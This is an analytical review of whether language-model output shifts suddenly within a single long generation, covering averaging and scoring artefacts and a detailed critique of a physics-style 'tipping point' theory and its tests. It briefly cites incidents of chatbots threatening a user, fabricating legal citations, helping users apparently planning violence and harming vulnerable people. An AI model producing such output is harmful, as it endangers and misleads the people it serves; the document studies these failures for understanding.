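# Sudden Shifts in Language Model Behavior Within a Single Long Generation

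## What counts as a sudden shift within one generation

A large language model is a program that continues a given text one small piece at a time, sometimes for tens of thousands of words. Long outputs sometimes go wrong partway through. For example, a model that has reasoned soundly for many pages may start to repeat itself, or a model that manages a warehouse may start arranging shipments of stock that does not exist. People who watch this happen often describe the change as sudden. It is hard to tell whether they are right, because researchers use "sudden" for several different findings, and ordinary ways of scoring and averaging can make a gradual decline look abrupt or an abrupt one look gradual.

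### How a model writes

The small pieces are tokens. Common words usually form a single token and rarer words break into parts, so that "beautiful" stays whole while "Leiden" becomes "Lei" and "den", as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). At each step the model takes in the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end and starts again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small conditional predictions:

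$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A generation is the text this process produces. The term also covers a long conversation, or a run in which a model uses software tools, as long as the model's earlier output stays in its input. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once, including the user's instructions, any documents, and what the model has already written.

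Inside the model each token is a vector of numbers, its hidden state, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For token $i$, the model computes a score $s_{ij}$ against each token $j$ up to that point, converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and takes a weighted average:

$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

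Here $v_j$ is a vector that the layer computes from the hidden state of token $j$. The weights are positive and sum to one, so adding tokens can reduce the weight on an instruction, an effect called attention dilution. Suppose one token of an instruction scores 5 and every other token scores 0. The instruction token gets 60% of the weight among 100 other tokens, 13% among 1,000, and about 1.5% among 10,000. A trained model can offset this by scoring the instruction higher, so how much dilution happens in practice has to be measured. The decline is smooth, so a sudden shift requires some later stage of the computation to change abruptly once the instruction's share gets too small. One theory offers a formula for when that happens.

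The user or developer controls how the model picks a token from its probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token. Otherwise it draws at random, after dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before the final softmax. Higher temperatures make the draw more random. If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature goes to zero.

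The most important fact about long outputs is that each token becomes input once it is written. A model can write a correction, but the mistake stays in the context. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model answering a question about the British head of state. If the model happens to write that the current year is 2021, it will go on to name Queen Elizabeth, and by then it will assign that answer a probability close to 1.

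The effect measurably lowers accuracy in conversation. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave models 48 math problems, revealing each problem one piece at a time. The models worked through the problems once with their own earlier replies in the context and once with only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved 43 problems without its replies and 33 with them. The two contexts also differ in length, so this comparison does not show that the content of the replies caused the whole drop.

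### Four ways a long run goes wrong

The first kind of failure is losing use of the context, where the information is still in the window but the output no longer depends on it as it should. In a second experiment, Şenol ran 100-turn conversations on topics such as budgets and inventories, in which a user might report that warehouse B had received 40 crates and then ask how many it now held. The transcript contained all the information needed to answer. Accuracy still fell from about 0.6 over the first five turns to about 0.1 after turn 20, even in conversations whose questions never got harder. When the same models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the transcript, they answered about two thirds of the later questions correctly.

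A repetition loop is a stretch in which the model restates the same text or idea without progress. For example, a model working on a sum writes that it should double-check the result, does so, and repeats both steps until it reaches its length limit.

Persona drift is movement away from the character a model was trained or instructed to keep. Despite its name, it can look sudden. In one of the best-known cases, Google's assistant Gemini threatened a student who was using it to study. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) lists this incident among its examples of sudden change.

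The last of the four concerns agents, which are models connected to tools that let them act and read the results. An agent's trajectory is the full record of its run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results. A meltdown is a shift from coherent work, which may already contain mistakes, to incoherent or looping behavior. For example, an agent sorting objects into rooms might lose track of a box, attempt an impossible move, and then repeat the attempt until it runs out of steps.

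Any of these failures may or may not involve a regime shift, which is a change in the kind of output that is short compared with the stretches before and after it, and that persists. A single odd sentence followed by recovery does not qualify. The onset is the token, sentence or step where the shift begins, under some stated rule. How sudden a shift looks also depends on the unit of measurement. A change that an agent completes within one step may have taken several hundred tokens of reasoning, but it will look instantaneous to someone who reads only the actions.

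### Three claims under one word

Comparing separate runs on inputs of different lengths does not show whether a model's behavior shifts within a run. A researcher might find, for example, that a model answers far fewer questions about documents of 64,000 tokens than about documents of 8,000 tokens, and may well report that performance "collapses" somewhere in between. But the model might do badly on every long document from the first word of its answer, in which case no run contains a change.

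Success can also drop sharply as a task gets harder. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, built simulated puzzles in which an agent has to keep track of rooms, containers and objects. They varied how many there were and ran 100 attempts at each setting. They called a drop a cliff only if they had strong statistical evidence that success fell by more than 30 percentage points between neighboring settings. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, succeeded every time with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. Tests at more closely spaced settings placed the boundary near 14.

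This striking result concerns task size, and it is compatible with almost any pattern within a run. Song and Cai also compared the agent's record of the puzzle with the true state at every step, and aligned the failed runs at their first invalid action. For the same model and puzzle, the record was 84% accurate three steps before that action, 68% two steps before, 51% one step before, and 39% at the action itself. So runs past the difficulty at which performance drops sharply seem to deteriorate over several steps. Even this is uncertain, because the figures are averages over many runs. If the record became inaccurate all at once in each run, but three steps before the invalid action in some runs and one step before in others, the average would decline in much the same way.

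Only a third kind of claim concerns a switch partway through a single run. Bigelow and colleagues took one answer by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and sampled many alternative continuations at each token to see how the text would likely end. On one trivia question, the continuations mostly ended in the right answer, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. From then on, nearly all of them ended in a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Li and colleagues cite other possible cases, including a demonstration in which Claude stopped writing code and began browsing pictures of Yellowstone.

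A regime shift in time requires this third claim, and evidence for the other two does not establish it. The third claim does not imply the other two either, since a model could switch abruptly in every run while its scores declined gently with both length and difficulty. After the token that flips the likely outcome, the text can still read normally for some time before it becomes visibly bad.

### What averaging does to a jump

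The share of agent runs that are still healthy can decline smoothly even when each run fails suddenly. Suppose every run is perfect until it fails completely and permanently at a single step, and that a run that hasn't yet failed always has a 1% chance of failing at the next step. This chance is called the hazard rate, a term that researchers who study long agent runs have borrowed from survival statistics. The share of runs still healthy after $t$ steps is $0.99^t$, which is 61% after 50 steps and 37% after 100.

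Suppose a different agent never breaks, but its chance of getting each step right shrinks by 1% from one step to the next. Its average accuracy is 61% at step 50 and 37% at step 100, and its whole accuracy curve is identical to the first agent's. More data on average accuracy therefore can't distinguish the two agents, but individual runs can. The first agent's runs are all correct up to some step and all wrong after it, while the second agent's runs mix right and wrong answers throughout.

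The results from Şenol's conversations are ambiguous in the same way. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy averaged 0.61 over turns 1 to 5, 0.25 over turns 6 to 20 and 0.09 after that. Şenol suggests that a model can misunderstand the task after one early error and consistently base its later answers on that misunderstanding, which would be an abrupt shift within each conversation. But the averages would look similar if the model gradually lost track of the task.

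Theory about the share of good outputs also can't show whether individual texts fail suddenly or gradually. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a bound on the probability that generated text stays within a set error tolerance. If each further token adds at least some minimum expected drift, the bound shrinks exponentially with length. A constant hazard rate produces this exponential shape, but other processes can too, and the bound applies whether a text drifts out of tolerance gradually or leaves it at a single token.

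Psychologists who study learning found decades ago that averages can hide sudden shifts, which in their field are improvements. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who leapt from chance to near-perfect accuracy, each at a different point in the task. The group average rose gradually, although none of the 50 improved gradually. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, add from animal research that pooling all the trials of a session blurs jumps even within one individual. A moving average has the same effect on scores for text. With a 20-turn window, an instant drop looks like a decline over 20 turns.

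The standard remedy is to find the onset in each run, align the runs at that point, and then average them. When Smith and Ell did this with their simulated learners, the jump reappeared. But aligning runs on an event can also create a false jump. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a constant 10% chance of being bad, and we align its outputs on the first bad sentence. The average will show no bad sentences before that point and 100% at it. Only the immediate return to 10% afterward reveals that the jump is false. Requiring the bad stretch to persist helps, but it introduces a milder bias, because the text before the onset can't contain a long bad stretch and the text after it can't begin with a good one. Smith and Ell checked for this by simulating 676 kinds of learner with known abilities, and concluded that the leap in their human data, about 41 percentage points, was almost entirely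 real. Studies of language models that align runs on a failure need a similar check.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a slope

The choice of score can create the opposite illusion. Suppose a 100-step task counts as solved only if every step is right. A model with 99% accuracy per step solves it 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$), while a model with 95% accuracy solves it 0.6% of the time ($0.95^{100}$). Someone who sees only the final scores will think the second model has collapsed, when it averages five errors per attempt instead of one.

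In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this arithmetic to challenge the then-popular claim that language models acquire certain abilities suddenly once they reach a certain size. If the chance $p$ of getting a single token right rises smoothly with size, the chance of getting all $L$ tokens of an answer right is roughly $p^L$, which stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises sharply. When they rescored the same outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on arithmetic by counting how many digits needed correcting, performance improved gradually with size. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had marked as emergent appeared under just two scores, one that required an exact match and one that gave a multiple-choice answer either full credit or none.

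Replies soon limited this argument but did not overturn it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave the correct option, a continuous score from 0 to 1. Performance still started rising at a particular point in training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training that appear at the same time in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary mix.

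The most useful reply for studying single generations is *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. The models fell into two groups, one that could handle longer sums than it had trained on and one that could not. The share in the successful group grew gradually with model size, so average performance rose smoothly even though individual sequences of increasingly large models showed jumps. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the jumps were not caused by the scoring method.

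All of this work compares different models, or one model at different stages of training. Its warning about scores also applies to a single long output. The formula $p^L$ applies less well because it assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false even for short sums. In a long generation, the model's earlier mistakes become part of its input, and one error may well raise the chance of the next. An all-or-nothing score can be the right one for a user who needs all 100 steps done, but it can't show when, or how fast, a run went wrong.

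### What evidence of abruptness needs

The evidence has to come from individual runs, for the reasons above, and this is more demanding than it sounds. A single run scored right or wrong at each turn contains little information. Şenol worked out the smallest drop in accuracy, $\delta$, that a simple alarm on a moving average can reliably catch:

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0+z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

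In this formula, $W$ is the number of turns in the window and $m$ is the number of conversations pooled at each turn. The $\sigma$ terms measure the random variation in right and wrong answers before and after the drop, and the $z$ terms set the allowed false alarm rate and the required detection rate. For one conversation with a 20-turn window, 80% starting accuracy, 5% false alarms and 80% detection, the drop must be at least 24 percentage points to be detected. Accounting for repeated checks at every turn raises this minimum to 38 points. In simulations of the detectors Şenol used, the drop had to be about 50 points. Pooling conversations makes much smaller drops detectable, but only if all the conversations change at the same turn, as they did in those simulations and as spontaneous failures do not.

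A continuous measure eases the problem because it gives more information about each point in a run than a right-or-wrong score does. Bigelow and colleagues, for example, sample continuations at every token to get a distribution over final answers.

Researchers have to fix the rule for identifying the onset of a shift before they look at the results. Otherwise, they can too easily reread a bad transcript and pick whichever sentence looks like the turning point. Song and Cai define the failure of an agent's record as the first step at which its accuracy, averaged over a set number of recent steps, drops below one half. This rule is clear, but the averaging can place the failure some steps after the damage starts. Şenol fixed the main analyses in advance and labeled the later ones as exploratory.

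Finally, a model with a break in it has to fit the data better than a model without one. Bigelow and colleagues measured how far the distribution of likely answers had moved from its starting point at each token. They then tested whether straight lines joined at one or more break points described this series better than a single straight line, and accepted a break when the odds favored it by more than nine to one. The test is sound, but a single straight line is a weak alternative. Joined lines will also fit a steep, smooth curve better than one line does, so passing the test rules out steady drift but not a fast, continuous transition.

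*Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) applied a stricter test for breaks to data on human learning. It compared the smooth curve that psychologists had long thought learning follows with a version of that curve that allowed breaks. Across 25,280 individual records of 500 measurements each, the version with breaks did better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

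Such comparisons are not always this clear. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, a neuroscience study, tested whether a brain signal that rises before a movement does so in a gradual ramp or a single step. About half of the individual trials fit a step better, and half fit a ramp better. The paper also cites work on artificial data in which the choice of sampling distribution could reverse the result. A single noisy run may not contain enough information to tell a ramp from a step, and a researcher with only a handful of failed transcripts will often have this problem.

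## A theory of tipping from diluted attention, and its tests

A sudden shift is easier to distinguish from a gradual one when a theory predicts where it will occur. Johnson and Huo (2025), two physicists at George Washington University, proposed such a theory in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*. They argue that a model's attention to its prompt thins out smoothly as it writes, and that the output then flips from good to bad at a position determined by the prompt and the model's training. In *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), Europa Press reported in October that the journal *Patterns* was publishing the team's work. Townsend (2026) covered it for readers in computer security in *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad*.

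The mathematics is correct for the simple system it describes, but it is much less clear that real models behave like that system. The published tests support the theory less than their headline figures suggest.

### Why attention spreads out

Part of the theory holds for any model that uses softmax. Suppose that all attention scores lie between a minimum $m$ and a maximum $M$, and that the text has $n$ tokens. The largest possible weight on one token is then

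$$\alpha_{\max}\ \le\ \frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}}=\frac{e^{M-m}}{n}$$

so the weight on every individual token must shrink toward zero as the text grows.

The score needed to offset this dilution grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. For the instruction token that had 60% of the weight among 100 others, keeping that share among 10,000 takes a score of 9.6 instead of 5. Most current models rescale their vectors to a standard magnitude before computing scores, which limits how high a trained model's scores can go, but that limit may be high enough for any text the model will see.

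The bound also applies only to single tokens. A thousand tokens with similar content can together keep a large share of the attention, even if each one's share is tiny. Johnson and Huo's theory depends on this, because the good output that a model has already written consists of many such tokens.

### The formula, step by step

Johnson and Huo reduce the language model to a single attention head, the smallest unit that computes a set of attention weights. In their model, every token is a fixed vector. $P$ stands for a neutral token in the user's prompt, $G$ for good output and $B$ for bad output. Each letter can represent a word or a whole class of sentences. A real model multiplies the vectors by learned matrices before comparing them. Johnson and Huo replace these matrices with the identity, so the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors, which is large when both are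 long and point in similar directions.

Suppose the prompt contains some neutral tokens $P_i$ and $g$ good tokens, and the model has since written $n$ good tokens. The head compares the latest token, a $G$, with every token so far. Each $P_i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{P_i\cdot G}$ and each good token a weight proportional to $e^{G\cdot G}$. The weighted average of all the vectors is the context vector:

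$$c_n=\frac{1}{Z_n}\Big[\sum_i e^{P_i\cdot G}P_i+(g+n)\,e^{G\cdot G}\,G\Big]$$

$Z_n$ is the sum of the unnormalized weights. The model next writes the token whose vector has the largest dot product with $c_n$. It therefore continues with $G$ while $c_n\cdot G$ is larger than $c_n\cdot B$. $Z_n$ divides both of these numbers, so it drops out of the comparison, and they are equal when

$$\sum_i e^{P_i\cdot G}\,P_i\cdot(G-B)\;=\;(g+n)\,e^{G\cdot G}\,G\cdot(B-G)$$

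Solving for $n$ gives the tipping point:

$$n^*=\frac{\sum_i e^{P_i\cdot G}\,P_i\cdot(G-B)}{e^{G\cdot G}\,G\cdot(B-G)}-g$$

The model writes good tokens until their number reaches $n^*$, rounded up, and then it writes a bad one. The numerator of $n^*$ is the lead that the prompt gives to good output, and the denominator is the amount by which each good token reduces that lead. If the prompt favors bad output, the answer is bad from the first token. If the prompt favors good output and $G\cdot B$ is smaller than $G\cdot G$, each good token increases the lead and the model never flips. A delayed flip can happen only if the prompt favors good output and $G\cdot B$ is larger than $G\cdot G$.

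A small example shows how this works. Let $G=(1,0)$, $B=(1.1,-1)$ and $P=(0,2)$, with one prompt token, no good tokens in the prompt, and only $G$ and $B$ as possible outputs. The prompt strongly favors $G$, since $P\cdot G=0$ and $P\cdot B=-2$. But good text slightly favors $B$, since $G\cdot B=1.1$ and $G\cdot G=1$. The formula gives

$$n^*=\frac{e^{0}\times 2}{e^{1}\times 0.1}\approx 7.4$$

so the model writes eight good tokens and then a bad one.

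| Good tokens written | Prompt's share of attention | Lead of G over B | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.000 | G |
| 1 | 27% | 0.465 | G |
| 2 | 16% | 0.226 | G |
| 4 | 8.4% | 0.077 | G |
| 6 | 5.8% | 0.021 | G |
| 7 | 5.0% | 0.005 | G |
| 8 | 4.4% | −0.008 | B |

The prompt's share changes as usual between the seventh and eighth good tokens, but it passes 4.8%, the level at which the two candidates tie in this example. The first bad token then makes the switch from good to bad much harder to reverse. It becomes the latest token, so the head compares everything with $B$, and $G$'s lead falls from −0.008 to −0.37. The model therefore has a regime shift, defined as a short change that persists.

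According to the formula, making the prompt resemble good output delays the flip exponentially. As $P$ changes from $(0,2)$ to $(1,2)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,2)$, $n^*$ rises from 7 to 19, 49 and 126. Johnson and Huo also use the formula to answer whether users should be polite to a chatbot. Words like "please" have little to do with the topic, so their vectors should be roughly perpendicular to both $G$ and $B$ and leave $n^*$ unchanged. More strangely, the last term means that good tokens already in the prompt count toward the total. Three of them would bring the flip in the example forward from the ninth output token to the sixth.

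Johnson and Huo summarize the mechanism as "attention spreading so thin it suddenly snaps", but I think their algebra makes this description misleading. In the example, adding 100 irrelevant tokens to the prompt cuts the prompt token's share after one good token from 27% to about 1%, far below the 4.8% at which the flip happened before. The flip still comes after eight good tokens, because the irrelevant tokens only increase $Z_n$, which cancels. The flip depends on the weight of the good output relative to the weight of the relevant part of the prompt, and text length matters only through that ratio.

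### Where the abruptness comes from

The example flips at a definite token because the model always picks the leading candidate. If it sampled at temperature 1 instead, it would have a 39% chance of writing $B$ after the first good token, and only about 1% of runs would reach eight good tokens. A lower temperature makes the flip point vary less but can't remove the variation, because the two candidates are almost equally likely to be sampled close to the flip. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, acknowledge that randomness broadens the transition, but they assume a temperature that is small compared with the gaps between candidates, which cannot hold close to the flip.

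Greedy decoding also weakens the claim that the tipping point is "hard-wired" from the start of a response, because the prompt fixes the whole output of any model that always picks its most probable token. The formula would be more informative if it could predict the position of the flip without running the model.

In this formula, a delayed flip also requires $B$ to be longer than $G$, because otherwise $B$ could not match $G$ better than $G$ matches itself. In the example, $B$ has length 1.49 and $G$ has length 1. A full model could move from one kind of text to another without any difference in length, because it has learned matrices between the tokens it reads and the token it writes. But the tests on real models use plain dot products, so their predictions of delayed flips depend on how long the vectors happen to be.

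The vectors also carry no meaning of their own, and in the toy examples the researchers choose them by hand. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026), which Johnson and Huo co-wrote, applies the theory to *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court rulings that ChatGPT had invented. The simulated prompt has two tokens for the undisputed facts and two for an unsettled legal question. The model repeats the facts for two tokens, produces six tokens of sound legal argument and then fabricates a case. Restrepo and colleagues call the unsettled question the main destabilizing element.

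In the simulation, the two tokens for the unsettled question delay the fabrication. Without them, the same vectors give only two tokens of sound argument before it. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) even uses these vectors to illustrate content that delays a flip. The simulation shows that a single attention head can produce a good run followed by a bad one, but it gives no reason to think that hard legal questions cause this in ChatGPT.

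### What happens with many layers

A real model has dozens of layers, and the theory's account of them has changed. In April 2025, Johnson and Huo expected flips in a single head to survive in a full model and perhaps grow stronger. That August, they argued that amplification was far more likely in very large commercial models, because successive layers can pull good and bad content close together. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, measured hidden states in openly available models and found that the competing dot-product gaps grew by a factor of up to 617 between the first layer and the next-to-last. They acknowledge that their picture is simplified, comparing it to a paper plane that can't capture all the details of modern aviation.

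A larger gap means a stronger preference at that layer, which is different from an earlier flip. The size of the growth is also hard to interpret. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, followed a prompt about whether the Earth is flat through Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They tracked the preference of the conversation's average hidden state for bad over good content. It was close to zero in the early layers, briefly favored the good answer, and ended 405 times larger than its early value in favor of the bad one. Because the early value was near zero, the ratio can be large without meaning much. The comparison with a question about the capital of France is more informative, because the same measure grew only 25 times there.

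*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), from the same group, derives the effect of depth directly. Each layer adds its output to its input. If the prompt is a single token and everything after it is good output, the hidden state at the latest position after $t$ layers is

$$r_n^{(t)}=L\,P+(2^t-L)\,G$$

where $L$ measures how much of the prompt has reached that position. The flip comes when the prompt's share, $L/2^t$, falls below a threshold. The threshold depends only on the three vectors, and in the worked example it is 4.8% at any depth. Depth changes how quickly the share falls, and it turns out to slow the fall. Every earlier position has already absorbed some of the prompt in the layers beneath, so the latest position receives prompt content from all of them as well as from the prompt itself.

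The effect is largest when attention is spread evenly. With one prompt token and eight others, perfectly even attention gives the prompt a share of 6% after one layer, 13% after two and 23% after three. With enough layers the prompt dominates, and the paper concludes that the flip is then delayed without limit. In this version of the theory, thinly spread attention protects the prompt's influence, which is nearly the opposite of the original explanation.

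When attention instead concentrates on very few tokens, the first five or so layers determine when the flip happens, and later ones barely matter. Trained models could lie anywhere between these extremes. The derivation also leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the vectors, and the feed-forward blocks between attention layers, which hold a large part of what a model has learned. It therefore can't establish whether depth delays flips in a real model.

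### What the 90% figure measures

To apply the formula to a real model, Johnson and Huo write six phrases for each side, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". They run the phrases through the model and average the hidden states in the next-to-last layer to get one vector for good content and one for bad. They then compare both vectors with the hidden state of the prompt. Johnson and Huo report that first-layer vectors give wrong predictions, so the version that works differs from the original, which relied only on fixed token vectors.

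For the best-known result, Johnson and Huo asked seven open models, with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. In 19 of 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether bad output would appear immediately or after a delay. The probability of scoring at least this high by flipping a coin is about 1 in 9,000. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* also reports 19 of 21 for seven models and three prompt domains, so the two papers are not independent confirmations.

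In the earlier test of the six smaller models, Johnson and Huo report that the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases and that always answering "immediate" was right in 13. The formula should be compared with that rule rather than a coin flip, because most of the outcomes were the same. A method as accurate as that rule would score 16 or better about 9% of the time. Even this calculation treats the 18 cases as independent, although they are three questions put to six related models.

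The definitions cause a more serious problem. The researchers predict an immediate flip if, after the model writes one token, the hidden state of the lengthened text matches bad content at least as well as good. They then record the observed flip as the first step at which the hidden state meets that same condition. At the first step, the prediction and the observation are the same test on the same vector, so an "immediate" prediction cannot be wrong. If the researchers applied the definitions as written, 13 of the 16 successes were guaranteed, and only the other five cases tested the formula. It got three of them right.

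An immediate flip is also not a shift within a generation, since the output is bad from the start. Most of the cases therefore don't show whether a model that has been writing well will suddenly stop. The "delayed" class is very broad, because it treats a flip after one token and a flip after 200 tokens as the same result. The 90% figure doesn't test the formula's distinctive prediction, which is the number $n^*$.

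In one check that did not rely on hidden states, Johnson and Huo generated 300 tokens for each combination of model and question, including a factual control, and had Claude label all 704 resulting sentences as good or bad. Human labels agreed with Claude's in every case. Excluding the control, the hidden-state measure indicated bad content in all 18 outputs, and by the paper's counts, bad sentences appeared in 16 of them. The measure and the labels therefore agreed in 16 of 18 cases, but always predicting bad content would have done equally well.

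The label "bad" also covered off-topic and degenerate text, which small models from 2019 to 2023 readily produce. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which shares most of its words with the false claim. This overlap is a problem for a method that represents a position as an average of phrases, because a good answer to a loaded question often has to mention the bad one.

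### From random blocks to commercial chatbots

Johnson and Huo also tested whether the flip still occurs when they add the parts of a transformer that the formula omits. They built one complete block with ten attention heads, normalization and a feed-forward part, and ran it with 50 different random settings. Every run produced a bad token within 12 steps, and 40 did so at step 5, compared with step 4 for the bare head.

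This result is less general than it sounds. Each head's attention matrices copied its part of the vector and added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.009, and the output matrix was the identity with similar noise, so the matrices were not random in the way an untrained model's are. The researchers also reused the token vectors from an example that was known to flip. The experiment shows that the flip still occurs with small disturbances and when other components are added. Training changes the matrices far more than this noise does, so running more random seeds would not show what a trained block would do.

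The evidence from commercial chatbots is more indirect still. Johnson and Huo draw on two reports by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In one, researchers sent 60 risky prompts to ChatGPT 20 times each and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. In the other, eight of ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses to users who were apparently planning violence. Johnson and Huo match features of these results, such as differences between topics and growing severity, to terms in the formula.

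Both reports count harmful responses, and a harmful response need not contain a change partway through. In the second study the user also escalated the conversation in four stages, so the answers could have changed because the questions did. Johnson and Huo had no access to the chatbots' hidden states. They calculated the sign of the preference for eight prompts from the ChatGPT study, but in Pythia-12B. The sign was correct each time, which is at most evidence that the prompts themselves lean toward harmful content.

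Sampling is another difference between the theory and chatbots in use. Johnson and Huo varied the temperature for two models answering a flat-Earth prompt. Pythia-12B's output went from repetitive to noisy as the temperature rose. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from Meta, moved irregularly between kinds of sentence at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.2, froze at 0.3 and 0.4, and became noisy at 0.5. Johnson and Huo interpret this as the behavior of a noisy nonlinear system. But there is only one classification at each temperature, so ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern.

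### The "Delusional Spirals" conversations

The largest test uses real conversations. A team at Stanford collected chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and labeled the messages for many kinds of content. Johnson and Huo analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 of these conversations to find what predicted an undesirable next reply. Odds ratios summarize the results. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 4.7 would raise a 10% chance to about 34%.

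| Predictor of an undesirable reply | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| Undesirable message from the user just before | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

These estimates are less certain than the number of replies suggests. Replies from one person resemble each other, so the analysis grouped them by participant, and the intervals depend mainly on having 19 people. With so few groups, the standard method tends to make intervals too narrow. As a rough check, doubling the standard errors would widen the interval for earlier undesirable content to 2.6 to 8.7 and the interval for the user's last message to 1.1 to 6.5, so both effects would remain. The interval for length would become 0.81 to 1.32, which is compatible with a meaningful effect in either direction.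 The reported p-value of about $10^{-23}$ for earlier content is unreliable as an exact figure.

How participants were selected also limits the results. All 19 people were in the data because something had gone wrong. People who had long conversations without trouble are missing, which could hide an effect of length or create a false one, and adding more participants selected the same way wouldn't fix this.

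Johnson and Huo argue that only their theory explains the order of the three odds ratios. The comparison is fragile because an odds ratio depends on the predictor's unit, and the three predictors are a fraction, a yes-or-no variable, and a length. A ratio of 1.04 for each additional message would multiply the odds about 30-fold or more over 100 messages, while the same ratio for a much larger unit would mean a negligible effect.

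A simpler explanation could also account for the order. Suppose each conversation has its own fixed chance of an undesirable reply, perhaps 5% in a chat about recipes and 60% in a chat about a secret mission. The fraction of earlier undesirable content would then strongly predict whether the next reply is undesirable, because it is evidence of which kind of conversation this is. Conversation length would have no predictive value, and no conversation would shift.

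Johnson and Huo's remaining analysis partly addresses this objection. They shuffled the labels within each conversation, which preserves its overall rate of undesirable replies, and measured the correlation between neighboring replies before and after. It was 0.09 in the real order and about −0.07 in the shuffled ones. Undesirable replies therefore cluster in time, and fixed differences between conversations can't explain all of the pattern.

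But the clustering is weak, with a correlation of 0.09. A 20-reply conversation with ten good replies followed by ten bad ones would have a correlation of 0.85. Label errors and conversations without a shift would both lower the figure, but 0.09 still looks more like undesirable replies that come and go than a single lasting switch in a typical conversation. The original formula predicts a single switch, after which bad output continues indefinitely.

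Johnson and Huo say the result confirms a prediction they published eleven months before the data appeared. They list three parts: earlier undesirable content matters more than length, an undesirable user message is a strong trigger, and undesirable behavior persists once it starts. The main text of the April 2025 paper does predict persistence within a single response, but it does not discuss multi-turn conversations, compare the effects of content and length, or single out the user's latest message. Some of the other two parts follows from the formula if we treat the whole conversation as a prompt, since bad tokens in the prompt can make the flip happen sooner. But a consequence they could have derived in advance is weaker evidence than a prediction they wrote down, so their claim to have predicted all three would need support from the paper's supplement.

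### What the missing effect of length means

Johnson and Huo count the absence of a length effect in the Stanford conversations as a success. They argue that it rules out explanations in which a long context gradually degrades a model's performance. But their own theory began as roughly that kind of explanation, with attention spreading over a growing text. In February 2026, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) still told journalists that outputs can shift abruptly as an AI's attention and processing become "overstretched".

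The formula is consistent with this result, because irrelevant text cancels out and only the balance between the relevant prompt and the good output matters. In a conversation, the user keeps adding to the prompt side. If the user in the worked example added another $P$ after every seven good tokens, the output would never flip, however long the conversation became. The missing effect of length therefore counts against the popular description of the theory but not against the formula. It also gives the formula little support, because the formula would be consistent with an effect of length too if the model wrote much more than the user.

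A better test would look only at conversations that have been good so far and measure whether the first bad reply becomes more likely as the good run gets longer. When the formula predicts a delayed flip, each good token brings the flip closer unless the user adds something to offset it. The probability of a first bad reply, given none so far (the hazard rate), should therefore rise with the amount of good output since the user last contributed relevant content. A constant hazard rate would suggest that bad replies arrive at random, and a falling one that good output reinforces itself. Logs like Stanford's could support this analysis if they also included people whose conversations went well.

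## Resampling experiments that find the tokens where an outcome is decided

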